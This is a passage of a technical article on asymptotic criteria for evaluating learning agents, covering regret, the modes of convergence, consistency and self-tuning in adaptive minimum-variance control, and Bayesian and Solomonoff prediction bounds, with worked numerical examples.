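# Asymptotic convergence and consistency criteria for evaluating learning agents

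## What a learning agent is and how its limit behaviour is described

A learning agent is a decision rule that starts without knowing how its environment responds to its actions and uses what it observes to act better later. Asymptotic criteria describe what happens as the agent's experience grows without bound: whether its estimates of the environment become correct, whether it ends up acting as well as someone who had known the environment from the start, and how much reward it loses on the way. Statisticians first developed such criteria for estimators. Control engineers adopted them in the 1970s and 1980s for regulators that have to estimate a system while controlling it, and in the early 2000s the criteria entered the theory of general agents, which deals with agents in almost arbitrary environments.

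### The loop

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot whose actions are motor commands, whose observations come from cameras and other sensors, and whose reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached its goal. The history is the list of all actions, observations and rewards so far.

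A policy is a function from histories to actions, or to probabilities of actions if the agent randomizes. An environment is a function from a history and an action to the probabilities of the next observation and reward. Leike usually treats an agent and its policy as the same thing. This works even for an agent that changes as it learns, because the policy takes the whole history as its argument, so whatever the agent learns is captured by how its actions depend on the past.

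The agent does not know which environment it faces, so theorists always state guarantees about it for a set of environments, called an environment class. The class may be narrow or may contain every environment that a computer program could simulate. The same agent can meet a criterion in one class and fail it in a larger one.

Bandits, named after slot machines, are the simplest class. The agent receives no observations, and its reward depends only on its latest action, through probabilities that never change. Suppose there are two levers. The left one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the right one pays 1 with probability 0.5, and otherwise they pay nothing. The agent knows only that each lever has some fixed probability of paying, so the class contains every pair of probabilities between 0 and 1. The agent still faces the choice that makes learning hard, between pulling the lever with the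 better record so far (exploitation) and pulling the one it knows less about (exploration).

### Value and regret

The value of a policy is the reward it can expect from now on. An infinite sum of rewards may diverge, so the usual device is a discount, a weight $\gamma_k$ on the reward at step $k$, with weights that add up to a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the sum of the weights from step $t$ onwards. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, after the history $h_{<t}$ of everything before step $t$, is then

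$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big].$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, the value also lies between 0 and 1. The optimal value $V^{*}_{\mu}$ is the highest value that any policy can reach from the same history. In the example, always pulling left has value 0.6, which is optimal, and always pulling right has value 0.5.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) points out that without the division by $\Gamma_t$, the value of every policy would shrink to zero, making limit statements trivial. With weights $\gamma_k = 0.9^k$, for example, the weights remaining at step 100 add up to about 0.00027. Without the division, the values of the best and worst policies could differ by no more than that, and every agent would pass a test that only requires the difference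 to go to zero.

Regret is the reward an agent has lost so far, compared with a policy that knew the environment from the start. Each pull of the right-hand lever loses 0.1 reward in expectation, so the expected regret after $T$ steps is 0.1 times the expected number of such pulls.

An agent can be optimal in terms of value while its regret keeps growing. The agent's value and the optimal value are both calculated from the current history, so past mistakes don't affect the comparison. Suppose that one early action leads to zero reward forever, while another would have given a reward of 1 at every step. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, note that an agent stuck in such a "hell" counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there. Its regret still grows by 1 at every step.

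### Why a limit

No agent can have a zero gap to the optimum at step 1 in every environment of the class. Before the first pull, it cannot distinguish the 0.6/0.5 bandit from its mirror image, where the right lever is better. If it pulls left with probability $p$, it loses $0.1(1-p)$ on average in the first bandit and $0.1p$ in the second, and at least one of these is 0.05 or more for any $p$. Lattimore and Hutter's general reason for using asymptotic definitions is that an agent in an unknown environment has to spend some time exploring, so it cannot follow the optimal policy at once.

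How long the agent needs to tell which lever is better depends on the environment. After $n$ pulls of each lever, the difference between the two observed averages has a standard error of roughly $0.7/\sqrt{n}$ if the levers pay out about half the time. If the true difference is $\Delta$, the agent needs about $2/\Delta^2$ pulls of each lever before $\Delta$ equals two standard errors. That is 200 pulls for a difference of 0.1, 20,000 for 0.01 and 2 million for 0.001. By describing behaviour in the limit, a theorist can give a guarantee without specifying in advance how hard the environment will be.

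### Four meanings of "converges"

For a sequence of plain numbers, convergence has one meaning. What an agent does is a random sequence, since the environment and often the agent itself involve chance, and then there are several. Let $X_t$ be some random quantity at step $t$, for instance the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value. It converges to zero

- almost surely, if with probability 1 the sequence that actually occurs tends to zero;
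- in probability, if for every $\varepsilon > 0$ the probability that $|X_t|$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ tends to zero;
- in mean, if the expected size of $X_t$ tends to zero;
- on average over time, or in Cesàro average, if the running average $(X_1 + \dots + X_t)/t$ tends to zero (here: with probability 1).

Almost sure convergence and convergence in mean each imply convergence in probability. For bounded quantities, such as values between 0 and 1, convergence in probability and convergence in mean are equivalent, and almost sure convergence implies the other three.

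A toy sequence shows how they differ. Let $X_t$ be 1 if the agent pulls the worse lever at step $t$ and 0 if it pulls the better one, and consider four schedules of wrong pulls. The last column gives the expected regret after $2^{20}-1$ steps, a little over a million, if each wrong pull adds 0.1.

| Schedule of wrong pulls | In probability, in mean | Almost surely | On average over time | Expected regret |
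|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: steps 1 to 1,000, then never | yes | yes | yes | 100 |
| Fading: at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, independently | yes | no | yes | 1.4 |
| Doubling: at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Blocks: all steps from $2^k$ to $2^{k+1}-1$ together, with probability $1/k$, independently for $k = 1, 2, \dots$ | yes | no | no | about 5,870 |

In the fading schedule, the probability of a wrong pull tends to zero, but the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ diverges, so if the pulls are independent, infinitely many wrong ones occur with probability 1 (the second Borel–Cantelli lemma). The doubling schedule has only $k+1$ wrong pulls in its first $2^k$ steps, a share that tends to zero, yet a wrong pull is certain at every power of two. In the block schedule, a wrong pull is unlikely at any given late step, but infinitely many wrong blocks still occur because the same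 sum diverges. Each wrong block takes up more than half of all the steps up to its end, which raises the running average above one half again.

The table shows that a schedule with stronger convergence can have higher regret. The early schedule converges in every sense but has a regret of 100, while the fading schedule has a regret of 1.4. The fading schedule's regret eventually becomes the larger of the two because it grows without bound, like a tenth of the logarithm of time, but it would take about $10^{434}$ steps to reach 100.

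The type of convergence also depends on which quantity $X_t$ stands for. Under the fading schedule, the value gap converges almost surely but the pulls do not. The value averages over the agent's own future coin tosses, so the gap at step $t$ is at most $0.1/t$ in every run.

When $X_t$ is the value gap, Lattimore and Hutter call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap tends to zero in every environment of the class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of the gap does. They treat deterministic environments; in stochastic ones, both definitions add "almost surely". Weak optimality and convergence in mean are different conditions, and neither implies the other. Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and colleagues (2016) explain in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that both allow infinitely many bad mistakes. Convergence in mean requires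 the probability of a bad mistake to go to zero, while weak optimality requires the fraction of time spent on bad mistakes to go to zero. With discount weights like $0.9^k$, the doubling schedule satisfies only weak optimality, and the block schedule satisfies only convergence in mean.

### "There is a time after which"

For deterministic environments, strong asymptotic optimality in a class $\mathcal{M}$ means that there is a policy $\pi$ such that for every environment $\mu$ in $\mathcal{M}$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a time $T$ after which the gap stays below $\varepsilon$. The order of these phrases matters. If "for every environment" came before "there is a policy", the claim would be trivial, since every bandit has a policy that is optimal from step 1, namely the one that always pulls the better lever. If "there is a time $T$" came before "for every environment",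 the claim would be far stronger, because the same $T$ would have to work for the whole class, whereas the usual guarantee lets $T$ depend on the environment.

No single deadline for finding the better lever works for all two-armed bandits, since $\Delta$ can be arbitrarily small. This is partly harmless, because choosing a lever that is worse by 0.001 reduces the reward very little. With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 0.01$, either lever is acceptable in such a bandit, and an agent can meet one deadline for all bandits, except with a small probability of failure. Such results are called PAC, for "probably approximately correct", and the deadline must normally also be polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and in one over the allowed probability of failure.

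Larger classes cannot avoid the problem this way. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) describes a class in which exactly one of $N$ actions earns a reward. Whatever order an agent tries the actions in, its first $N-1$ tries all fail in some environment of the class. The limit statement is still true, because the agent then knows which action is rewarded, but it is useless at the sizes Hutter has in mind, with a lifetime of around $2^{32}$ steps and some $2^{65536}$ possible combinations of action and perception. If the class contains such a problem for every $N$, no single time bound holds for all its environments.

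Leike gives an example in which a path to higher reward never opens in one environment and opens at step $k$ in the $k$-th alternative. Up to any fixed step $T$, all the alternatives with $k > T$ behave exactly like the first environment, so nothing the agent does before $T can reveal which of them it is in. The agent therefore has to explore infinitely often. For this reason, Leike rules out PAC-style deadlines for general environments and gives no convergence rates.

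In a random environment, $T$ also depends on chance. Almost sure convergence means that in almost every run there is a time after which the gap stays small, and this time can differ from run to run.

### Where the criteria come from

Consistency (the estimates converge to the truth) and efficiency (they converge at the best attainable rate) were originally properties of estimators that do not influence their data. Adaptive control extended estimation to systems that the estimates do influence. A self-tuning regulator, for example, identifies a system in real time and uses the current estimates to control it. The workshop paper *Self tuning regulators MIT workshop 1975* (1975) lists such regulators as one of three lines of work on adaptive control. Another line, stochastic control, had given insight but had not yet been implemented.

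Kumar and Praly (1987), in *Self-Tuning Trackers*, credit Åström, Wittenmark and Ljung with the pioneering work, and Goodwin and several co-authors with the first proofs that an adaptive controller reaches the minimal long-run cost. Kumar and Praly distinguish this property, self-optimality, from self-tuning, in which the control law converges to the optimal one, and from strong consistency, in which the parameter estimates converge almost surely. Ren (1991), in *Stochastic adaptive system theory for identification, filtering, prediction and control*, studies the same properties together with rates of convergence. The bandit's dilemma also arises here, because good control conflicts with gathering informative data. The memorial volume *Time Series and Related Topics. In Memory of Ching-Zong Wei* describes one solution, in which occasional random probing inputs, combined with a rewritten model,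 yielded asymptotically efficient regulators.

Kumar and Varaiya's textbook *Stochastic Systems* (1986) brought estimation and adaptive control together, and Hutter later applied its criteria to general agents. He had proposed AIXI, an agent meant to cope with any computable environment, and needed to say in what sense it might be optimal. Citing the textbook, he listed consistency, self-tunability, self-optimization, efficiency, unbiasedness, and asymptotic or finite convergence as candidates. He added Pareto optimality, which a policy has if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He thought some of these concepts were stronger than necessary and others weaker than one would like, but good enough to start with. He wrote that theorems that guarantee learning only in the limit are often "too weak to be useful from a practical point of view",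 even if they point in the right direction.

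## Choosing a criterion: consistency, self-tuning, self-optimization and efficiency

The right criterion on Hutter's list depends on the decision it has to support. Paper mills, where self-tuning regulators began, are an example. Singh, Mete and colleagues (2024) explain in *Finite Time Logarithmic Regret Bounds for Self-Tuning Regulation* that a mill has to guarantee a minimum weight for its paper, so it aims above that minimum by a multiple of the standard deviation. If the weight varies less, the mill can aim lower and save pulp. The mill's owner therefore cares about the variance of the output, not about whether the controller has the right model of the machine. An engineer who wants to design a different controller from the same model does care whether the model is right.

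### Four definitions in one system

A system with one input and one output is enough to define the criteria:

$$y(t+1) = a\,y(t) + b\,u(t) + w(t+1).$$

Here $y$ is the output (for instance, the deviation of the paper's weight from its target), $u$ is the input the agent chooses, and $w$ is independent noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The agent does not know the numbers $a$ and $b$. Its goal is minimum variance, which means making the long-run average of $y^2$ as small as possible.

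An agent that knew $a$ and $b$ would choose $u(t) = -(a/b)\,y(t)$. This cancels everything predictable about the next output and leaves $y(t+1) = w(t+1)$, so the average of $y^2$ tends to $\sigma^2$. Kumar and Praly prove that no controller can do better in the long run, even if it knows the parameters, because the next noise term is unpredictable. A learning agent forms estimates $a_t$ and $b_t$ instead. If it acts as though they were the truth (certainty equivalence), its control law is $u(t) = -k_t\,y(t)$ with $k_t = a_t/b_t$. The four criteria are then:

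- Consistency: the estimates $(a_t, b_t)$ converge to $(a, b)$. Strong consistency means that they do so almost surely.
- Self-tuning: the control law converges to the optimal one, so $k_t \to a/b$ almost surely.
- Self-optimization, or self-optimality: the average cost $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t \le T} y(t)^2$ converges to $\sigma^2$ almost surely.
- Asymptotic efficiency: the estimation error shrinks, or the regret grows, at the best rate and with the best constant that any admissible method can reach.

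Singh and colleagues define regret in this problem as $R_T = \sum_{t \le T} (y(t) - w(t))^2$, where $y(t)$ is the output and $w(t)$ is the part of it that would remain under perfect control. The slowest that regret can grow is $\sigma^2(p+q-1)\log T$, where $p$ and $q$ are the numbers of past outputs and inputs in the model. For the system above, this is $\sigma^2 \log T$. Self-optimization requires only that $R_T/T$ tend to zero.

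For a general agent, the environment's probabilities replace the parameters, the policy replaces the control law, and reward replaces cost. Hutter defines self-optimization as convergence of the agent's average value, counted from the first step, to the optimal average. Strong and weak asymptotic optimality instead compare the agent's value with the optimal value only from the current history onward.

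Each criterion supports a different decision. Consistency determines whether an engineer can reuse the learned model for another purpose. Self-tuning determines whether she can switch off learning after a while and keep the resulting controller, which is why Kumar and Praly call the property one of "fundamental interest". Self-optimization matters to someone who will leave the agent running and collect the results, and efficiency matters to someone choosing between two agents that both eventually perform optimally.

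Hutter's list also includes unbiasedness, finite convergence and Pareto optimality. An estimator is unbiased if its expected value equals the truth at every sample size, so unbiasedness is not an asymptotic property. Finite convergence means that the estimate or policy is exactly right from some step onwards. Hutter regards Pareto optimality as necessary but not sufficient for an optimal agent.

### Which criterion implies which

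| From | To | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Self-tuning | Yes, if the agent acts on its estimates and the optimal law varies continuously with the parameters near their true values |
| Self-tuning | Self-optimization | Yes, if the system stays stable and early mistakes have no lasting effect |
| Efficiency (in regret) | Self-optimization | Yes, if the best possible regret grows more slowly than $T$ |
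| Self-optimization | Self-tuning | Often in minimum variance control, if the law comes from slowly changing estimates; not in general |
| Self-tuning | Consistency | Only if something outside the control loop excites the system enough |
| Consistency | Efficiency | No |
| Self-optimization | Efficiency | No |
| Efficiency (in regret) | Self-tuning | No |

The condition in the first row is easy to satisfy in the linear system if $b$ is not zero, but harder to satisfy for general agents. Hutter points out that an agent's behaviour may not converge even if its predictions converge to the truth, for two reasons. When two actions are almost equally good, a tiny error in the model can change which one the agent ranks higher, although this has little effect on performance. More seriously, predictions may converge for the actions the agent takes but stay wrong for the ones it doesn't take.

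In the second row, stability matters because the limit of the policy does not reflect what happened earlier. If an agent's first action leads to a "hell" of zero reward, the agent counts as acting optimally from then on, but its average reward is 0, when another first action would have made it 1. In the linear system, a wrong input throws off the next output, but the next correct input cancels the effect.

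### Self-tuning without consistency

Let $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.4$. The best control is $u = -2y$, since $a/b = 2$. Suppose the agent estimates $(a, b)$ as $(1.2, 0.6)$. Both estimates are 50% too high, but their ratio is still 2, so the agent uses the optimal law.

More data will not correct the estimate as long as the agent keeps to $u = -2y$. The agent's model predicts a next output of $1.2y - 0.6 \cdot 2y = 0$ plus noise, and the true system gives $0.8y - 0.4 \cdot 2y = 0$ plus noise. Every pair with ratio 2 yields this same prediction, so all these pairs fit the data equally well.

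A deliberate deviation would expose the error. If the agent sets $u = 1$ when $y = 0$, the true system's output averages 0.4, while the model predicts 0.6. With noise of variance 1, about 100 such probes make the difference of 0.2 equal to two standard errors. But every probe makes the output worse and has no benefit for the controller as long as its task stays the same.

The wrong estimate does matter if the task changes. Suppose the engineer uses the estimate $(1.2, 0.6)$ to design a fixed controller that should hold the output at 1 instead of 0. The controller sets $u = (1 - 1.2y)/0.6$, but the true system's output settles around 0.67. If the agent kept learning, it would detect the error, because the input is no longer a fixed multiple of the output, so $a$ and $b$ can be estimated separately from the data.

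Kumar and Praly generalize this to a condition on the reference trajectory, the sequence of values that the output should follow. They call a trajectory sufficiently rich of order $l$ if, within every late enough window of some fixed length, its blocks of $l$ successive values span all $l$ dimensions by a fixed margin. A nonzero constant has order 1, and a sine wave generally has order 2. For an arbitrary trajectory, their estimates are strongly consistent if the order is at least the number of input coefficients plus the number of coefficients that describe how the noise is correlated over time. A constant target is often not rich enough. In that case they use a smaller estimator that does not try to identify all the noise coefficients, and they show that it still self-tunes.

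Correlated noise can produce the same separation. If a term $c\,w(t)$ is added to the system, the output under optimal control equals the noise, so $c\,w(t)$ equals $c\,y(t)$ and the best law is $u = -\frac{a+c}{b}\,y$. The controller needs the sum $a + c$, so it acts optimally when its estimate of $a$ is off by exactly $c$. The workshop paper *Self tuning regulators* (1975) had already called it surprising that the regulator also converges to minimum variance when $c \neq 0$, because the argument from unbiased least-squares estimates covers only $c = 0$.

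These results don't automatically carry over to other objectives. Suppose the agent minimizes the average of $y^2 + u^2$, which also penalizes its inputs and is a simple case of linear quadratic control. The best law still has the form $u = -ky$, but $k$ now depends on $a$ and $b$ separately. It is 0.48 for the true parameters and 1.06 for the estimate $(1.2, 0.6)$. Using 1.06 in the true system raises the long-run average of $y^2 + u^2$ by about 26%. The data would contradict this particular estimate, but not some others. Campi and Kumar (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Control of an LQG System*, recall that an agent using certainty equivalence can settle on a wrong estimate and perform strictly worse in the long run.

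Van Schuppen (1994), in *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems*, distinguishes the two kinds of objective by comparing three closed loops. The ideal system combines the true plant with the controller designed for it, the real system combines the true plant with the controller designed for the estimate, and the imaginary system combines the estimated plant with its own controller. Learning can stop once the real and imaginary systems produce statistically identical outputs, since no further output data will then contradict the estimate. Van Schuppen says that tuning holds if the real system then always does as well as the ideal one, so his definition concerns the value of the objective, not the control law. In the $a/b$ example all three systems produce pure noise, and tuning holds. He proves that tuning holds for minimum variance control and for pole placement, in which the designer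 prescribes how fast disturbances die out, and shows that it fails for linear quadratic control even when the agent observes the full state. He conjectures that tuning holds exactly when the value of the objective can be computed from the output of the closed loop. That would explain the difference, since a penalty on inputs does not show up in the outputs.

### The theorem of Becker, Kumar and Wei

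The $a/b$ example shows that an agent may stay at a wrong estimate, but not whether a learning rule would ever lead it there. Becker, Kumar and Wei (1985), in *Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm*, prove that when one standard rule is used for minimum variance regulation, the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameter vector. The limit differs from the true vector with positive probability, and in some cases with probability 1. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989), in *A Robust Adaptive Minimum Variance Controller*, explain that this is harmless because the control law uses only ratios of the estimates, so it converges to the optimal law almost surely.

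Write $\theta_t = (a_t, b_t)$ for the estimate and $\varphi_t = (y(t), u(t))$ for the current data. The stochastic approximation rule is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \mu\,\frac{\varphi_t}{r_t}\,y(t+1), \qquad r_t = 1 + \sum_{k \le t} |\varphi_k|^2,$$

with a constant $\mu$. The controller picks $u(t)$ so that its model predicts an output of zero, which means $a_t\,y(t) + b_t\,u(t) = 0$. The vector $\varphi_t$ is therefore perpendicular to $\theta_t$, and so is every correction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of the estimate can never shrink.

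This guarantees a wrong limit in some cases. The true vector $(0.8, 0.4)$ has length 0.89. If an agent starts from the guess $(1, 1)$, its estimate has length 1.41. Since that length can only grow, the estimate ends up at least 1.58 times as long as the true vector.

Kumar and Praly extend the rest of the argument to tracking. The length of the estimate converges, and so does its distance from the true vector $\theta$. By self-optimization, the predictable part of the output vanishes on average. The steps between successive estimates also shrink to zero. Together, these facts imply that the estimate converges to a multiple $\xi\theta$ of the true vector along some subsequence of times. Every other limit point must have the same length as $\xi\theta$ and the same distance from $\theta$, so it lies on two spheres through $\xi\theta$, one centred at the origin and one at $\theta$. These spheres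 meet only at $\xi\theta$, because it is on the line through their centres. The whole sequence therefore converges to $\xi\theta$.

A remark by Kumar and Praly shows that the size of the estimate means little. Multiplying both $\mu$ and the initial guess by ten makes every later estimate ten times as large but leaves all inputs and outputs unchanged. For a given noise sequence, at most one choice of scale could lead to the true parameters.

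Becker and colleagues' theorem assumes that the system has no reduced-order minimum variance controller, meaning an optimal controller simpler than the one the agent is tuning. A system with two past outputs, with coefficients 0.8 and 0.4, and two past inputs, with coefficients 0.4 and 0.2, violates this assumption. Here $u = -2y$ is optimal again, and so is the law that follows from the estimates $(0.8, 0.8r)$ and $(0.4, 0.4r)$ for any $r$ between $-1$ and 1. The estimates that lead to optimal control no longer lie on a single line, and Becker and colleagues prove only Cesàro convergence to a minimum variance controller, so the agent can still return to a bad law, though ever more rarely.

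Praly and colleagues list further assumptions behind such results: the system is linear and of known order, the noise satisfies certain statistical conditions and is not too strongly correlated over time, and the system is minimum phase, so that a fixed minimum variance law does not need ever larger inputs. They note that real systems often violate these assumptions, and that a small change to a linear system can raise its order arbitrarily.

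The theorem also depends on the learning rule. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1987) wrote that it was not yet known whether the original self-tuning regulator, which uses least squares, was even stable. Singh and colleagues report that a 1991 proof established stability, self-optimization and self-tuning for a least-squares version that adds a diminishing amount of random excitation to the input.

Later work replaced the geometric argument with one that covers more algorithms. Ren and Kumar (1994), in *Stochastic adaptive prediction and model reference control*, show for both least-squares and gradient rules that the estimates converge to the null space of a certain matrix, the set of vectors that the matrix sends to zero. The $a/b$ example shows what such a set looks like. Under $u = -2y$, the covariance matrix of $(y, u)$ is

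$$\sigma^2\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its null space consists of all multiples of $(0.8, 0.4)$. The noise in the system provides enough variation to bring the estimates onto this line but not to any particular point on it. Ren calls this "internal excitation" and finds that it suffices for a minimum variance regulator to self-tune, whereas convergence to the true parameters requires excitation from outside.

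### Self-optimization without self-tuning

An agent can be self-optimizing even if its control law never settles. For example, an agent in the same system might learn the optimal law, $u = -2y$, but apply $u = 0$ at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 such errors in a million steps. Each adds about $0.64\sigma^2$ to the regret, because the agent fails to cancel the $0.8y$ that the system carries over. The total is roughly $13\sigma^2$, or 0.0013% of the cost over the million steps, and the average cost still converges to $\sigma^2$.

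This seems to contradict Ren, who finds that self-optimization in the mean-square sense generally implies self-tuning in adaptive minimum variance problems, but Ren studies control laws that the agent computes from its estimates with standard learning rules. The difference matters because Kumar and Praly's proof relies on the law changing very little from step to step, so that a bad law lasts for many steps and affects the average. The proof doesn't cover an agent that jumps to a bad law and back within one step.

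Scheduled errors also have a practical use. Singh and colleagues propose a regulator, PIECE, that injects random inputs in short episodes. The episodes start at step 1 and then at step $\exp(i^2)$ for $i = 2, 3, \dots$, or about steps 55, 8,100 and 8.9 million. They supply the outside excitation that the control loop lacks. A deployed PIECE regulator would therefore keep deliberately deviating from its best control law forever.

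Whether such deviations make an agent inefficient depends on their spacing. Errors at powers of two add about $0.92\,\sigma^2 \log T$ to the regret, when the best possible total is $\sigma^2 \log T$. The regret of an agent that makes them grows at the optimal rate, but with too large a constant. Episodes at $\exp(i^2)$ number only about $\sqrt{\log T}$, so their share of the regret vanishes in the limit, and an otherwise efficient agent remains efficient.

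PIECE is also an example of consistency without efficiency. It computes estimates from the probing episodes alone, and Singh and colleagues show that these are consistent but add that they need not be efficient, because they use only a small fraction of the data. Halving a standard error takes four times as much data, so an agent with three equally long episodes would need twelve, which it would not have until step $e^{144}$, more than $10^{62}$. PIECE therefore relies most of the time on a different estimator, which uses all the data, and keeps the consistent estimates as a check on it.

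A self-optimizing agent can do far worse than any of these agents, since its regret may grow like $\sqrt{T}$ or even like $T/\log T$. In linear quadratic control, no agent can in general do better than regret of order $\sqrt{T}$, so the standard for efficiency also depends on the objective. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) argues that limit results matter less in practice because many applications have a finite effective horizon, and recommends regret as the more sensitive criterion.

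### What the evaluator has to know

To check consistency, an evaluator needs the true parameters. She has them in a simulation, but for a physical system she would have to run a separate experiment with inputs chosen for the purpose, and if she can do that, she may not need the agent's estimates. Demanding consistency makes sense when someone will use the model for a different task or objective. Otherwise it can be counterproductive, because it forces the agent to probe a system it already controls well.

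Checking for self-tuning requires knowing the optimal policy, because a policy that has stopped changing may have stopped at the wrong one. In minimum variance control, however, the evaluator can check without knowing the system parameters $a$ and $b$. She freezes the controller at $u = -ky$ and estimates the correlation between successive outputs, which equals $a - bk$ and is zero only for the optimal $k$. If $k$ is 1.9 instead of the optimal 2, the correlation is 0.04, which she can estimate from a run of 10,000 steps with a standard error of 0.01.

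To test for self-optimization, the evaluator needs only the reward or cost that the agent achieved and the optimal long-run average. In the regulation problem the optimal average is the noise variance, but in most other problems it may be hard to get because it requires solving a planning problem. The test is also less sensitive than a test of the policy. The controller with $k = 1.9$ raises the average cost by 0.16%, while the sampling error of the average over 10,000 steps is about 1.4% if the noise is Gaussian. Someone who is only buying the output can ignore such a difference, but someone who wants to copy the controller into a hundred other machines may prefer to test the policy.

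Checking efficiency requires the most information, because the evaluator must know the regret, the lower bound, and the class of methods for which the bound holds. Even an evaluator who knows $\sigma^2$ exactly cannot determine the regret from the costs of one run. Over a million steps, the total cost fluctuates by about $1{,}400\sigma^2$ from chance alone, while an efficient agent's regret is about $14\sigma^2$. The definition by Singh and colleagues avoids this problem by subtracting the actual noise at every step, but that noise is known only in simulation.

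## Proving that an agent's predictions become correct

The regulator that estimated $(a, b)$ as $(1.2, 0.6)$ predicted its next output correctly, although both estimates were wrong. Correct prediction is therefore weaker than consistency and easier to prove. In the simplest case, the agent watches a sequence of symbols $x_1, x_2, \dots$ that it cannot influence and gives a probability for each next symbol. For an agent that acts, the same proofs cover only its predictions about the consequences of the actions it takes.

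### The mixture argument

Suppose the agent has a finite or countable list of hypotheses, each of them a probability distribution over sequences. It gives every hypothesis $\nu$ a positive prior weight $w_\nu$, with weights that add up to 1, and predicts with the weighted average, the Bayesian mixture:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(x_{1:n}),$$

where $x_{1:n}$ stands for the first $n$ symbols. As data arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted well, and the updated weights form the posterior. Suppose also that the true distribution $\mu$ is on the list. This second assumption is realizability.

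Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, starts from the fact that no term of the sum is negative. The mixture therefore gives any sequence at least $w_\mu$ times its true probability, however long the sequence is:

$$\xi(x_{1:n}) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n}).$$

He measures the error at step $t$ by the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities of the next symbol, given the symbols so far:

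$$d_t = \sum_{x} \mu(x \mid x_{<t}) \ln \frac{\mu(x \mid x_{<t})}{\xi(x \mid x_{<t})}.$$

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the two predictions agree. Its unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. When the errors are added up, the sum of logarithms becomes the logarithm of a product, and the product of the step-by-step probabilities is the probability of the whole sequence. With expectations under $\mu$,

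$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}[d_t] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{\xi(x_{1:n})}\Big] \le \ln \frac{1}{w_\mu}.$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $n$, so it also bounds the total over all time. If non-negative terms have a finite expected sum, they tend to zero almost surely, so the predictions become correct.

If the truth has prior weight $1/1024$, the total expected error is at most $\ln 1024 = 6.93$ nats, so at most 693 steps can have an expected error above 0.01 nats. With two possible symbols, an error of 0.01 nats means the predicted probability is off by at most 0.071.

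The bound does not determine when the errors occur. Take 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, each with its own ten-digit binary code. Each hypothesis generates zeros except at steps 1 million, 2 million, and so on up to 10 million, where it generates the digits of its code. The mixture predicts perfectly for the first 999,999 steps without learning anything about the code. At each of the ten code steps it gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each, for an error of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The total is $\ln 1024 \approx 6.93$, which equals the bound, so the bound cannot be improved. Longer gaps between the digits would delay the errors by any amount.

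*Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a related bound on the error still to come, using the posterior weight of the true hypothesis instead of its prior weight. After three digits of the code, that weight is $1/128$ and the remaining error is $\ln 128 = 4.85$ nats. An evaluator can rarely use this bound, because it requires knowing which hypothesis is true.

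The same work bounds the total error in a single run as well as its average over runs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total error is at most $e \cdot \ln\frac{6}{\delta} \cdot \big(\ln\frac{2}{\delta} + \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}\big)$. For $w_\mu = 1/1024$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is 213 nats, while Markov's inequality alone would give 693 nats.

Hutter also bounds the loss that results from prediction errors. Suppose each decision costs between 0 and 1, and someone who knew $\mu$ would expect to lose $L$ in total. An agent that minimizes its expected loss under the mixture then loses at most $2D + 2\sqrt{LD}$ more in expectation, where $D$ is the total relative entropy. With $D = 6.93$ and $L = 10{,}000$, the extra loss is at most 540, or 5.4%, and with $L$ at a million it is at most 0.53%. If the sequence is deterministic, we can bound the number of mistakes directly. Each time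 the mixture's most probable symbol is wrong, the mixture gave the true symbol probability at most 1/2, so the probability it assigns to the true sequence falls by at least half. That probability can never fall below $1/1024$, so there are at most ten mistakes.

### Solomonoff's bound

The results so far depend on the list of hypotheses. Solomonoff's list contains every distribution that a computer program can compute (technically, a somewhat larger class), and a hypothesis $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. The mixture bound becomes $K(\mu) \ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats per bit of program length. If the shortest program is ten bits long, the bound is 6.93 nats, as in the earlier example. If it is a million bits long, the bound is about 693,000 nats.

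Rathmanner and Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), call this convergence rapid because, for a deterministic computable sequence, the probability assigned to a wrong next symbol is below $1/t$ at all but a vanishing fraction of steps. Leike, in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, adds that it is also slow, because the same probability tends to zero more slowly than any computable function. Both statements hold because the agent can still predict badly at rare late steps. The choice of programming language also changes $K$ by a constant, which can be large enough to make the guarantee useless for any realistic number of steps.

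No program can carry out Solomonoff's prediction exactly, and no computable substitute can match its guarantee. Given any predictor, one can build a sequence whose next symbol is always the one to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, so the predictor errs at every step. If the predictor is a program, the sequence is computable, so Solomonoff's guarantee covers it. Leike uses this construction to show that no predictor learns to predict every sequence.

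### Merging of opinions

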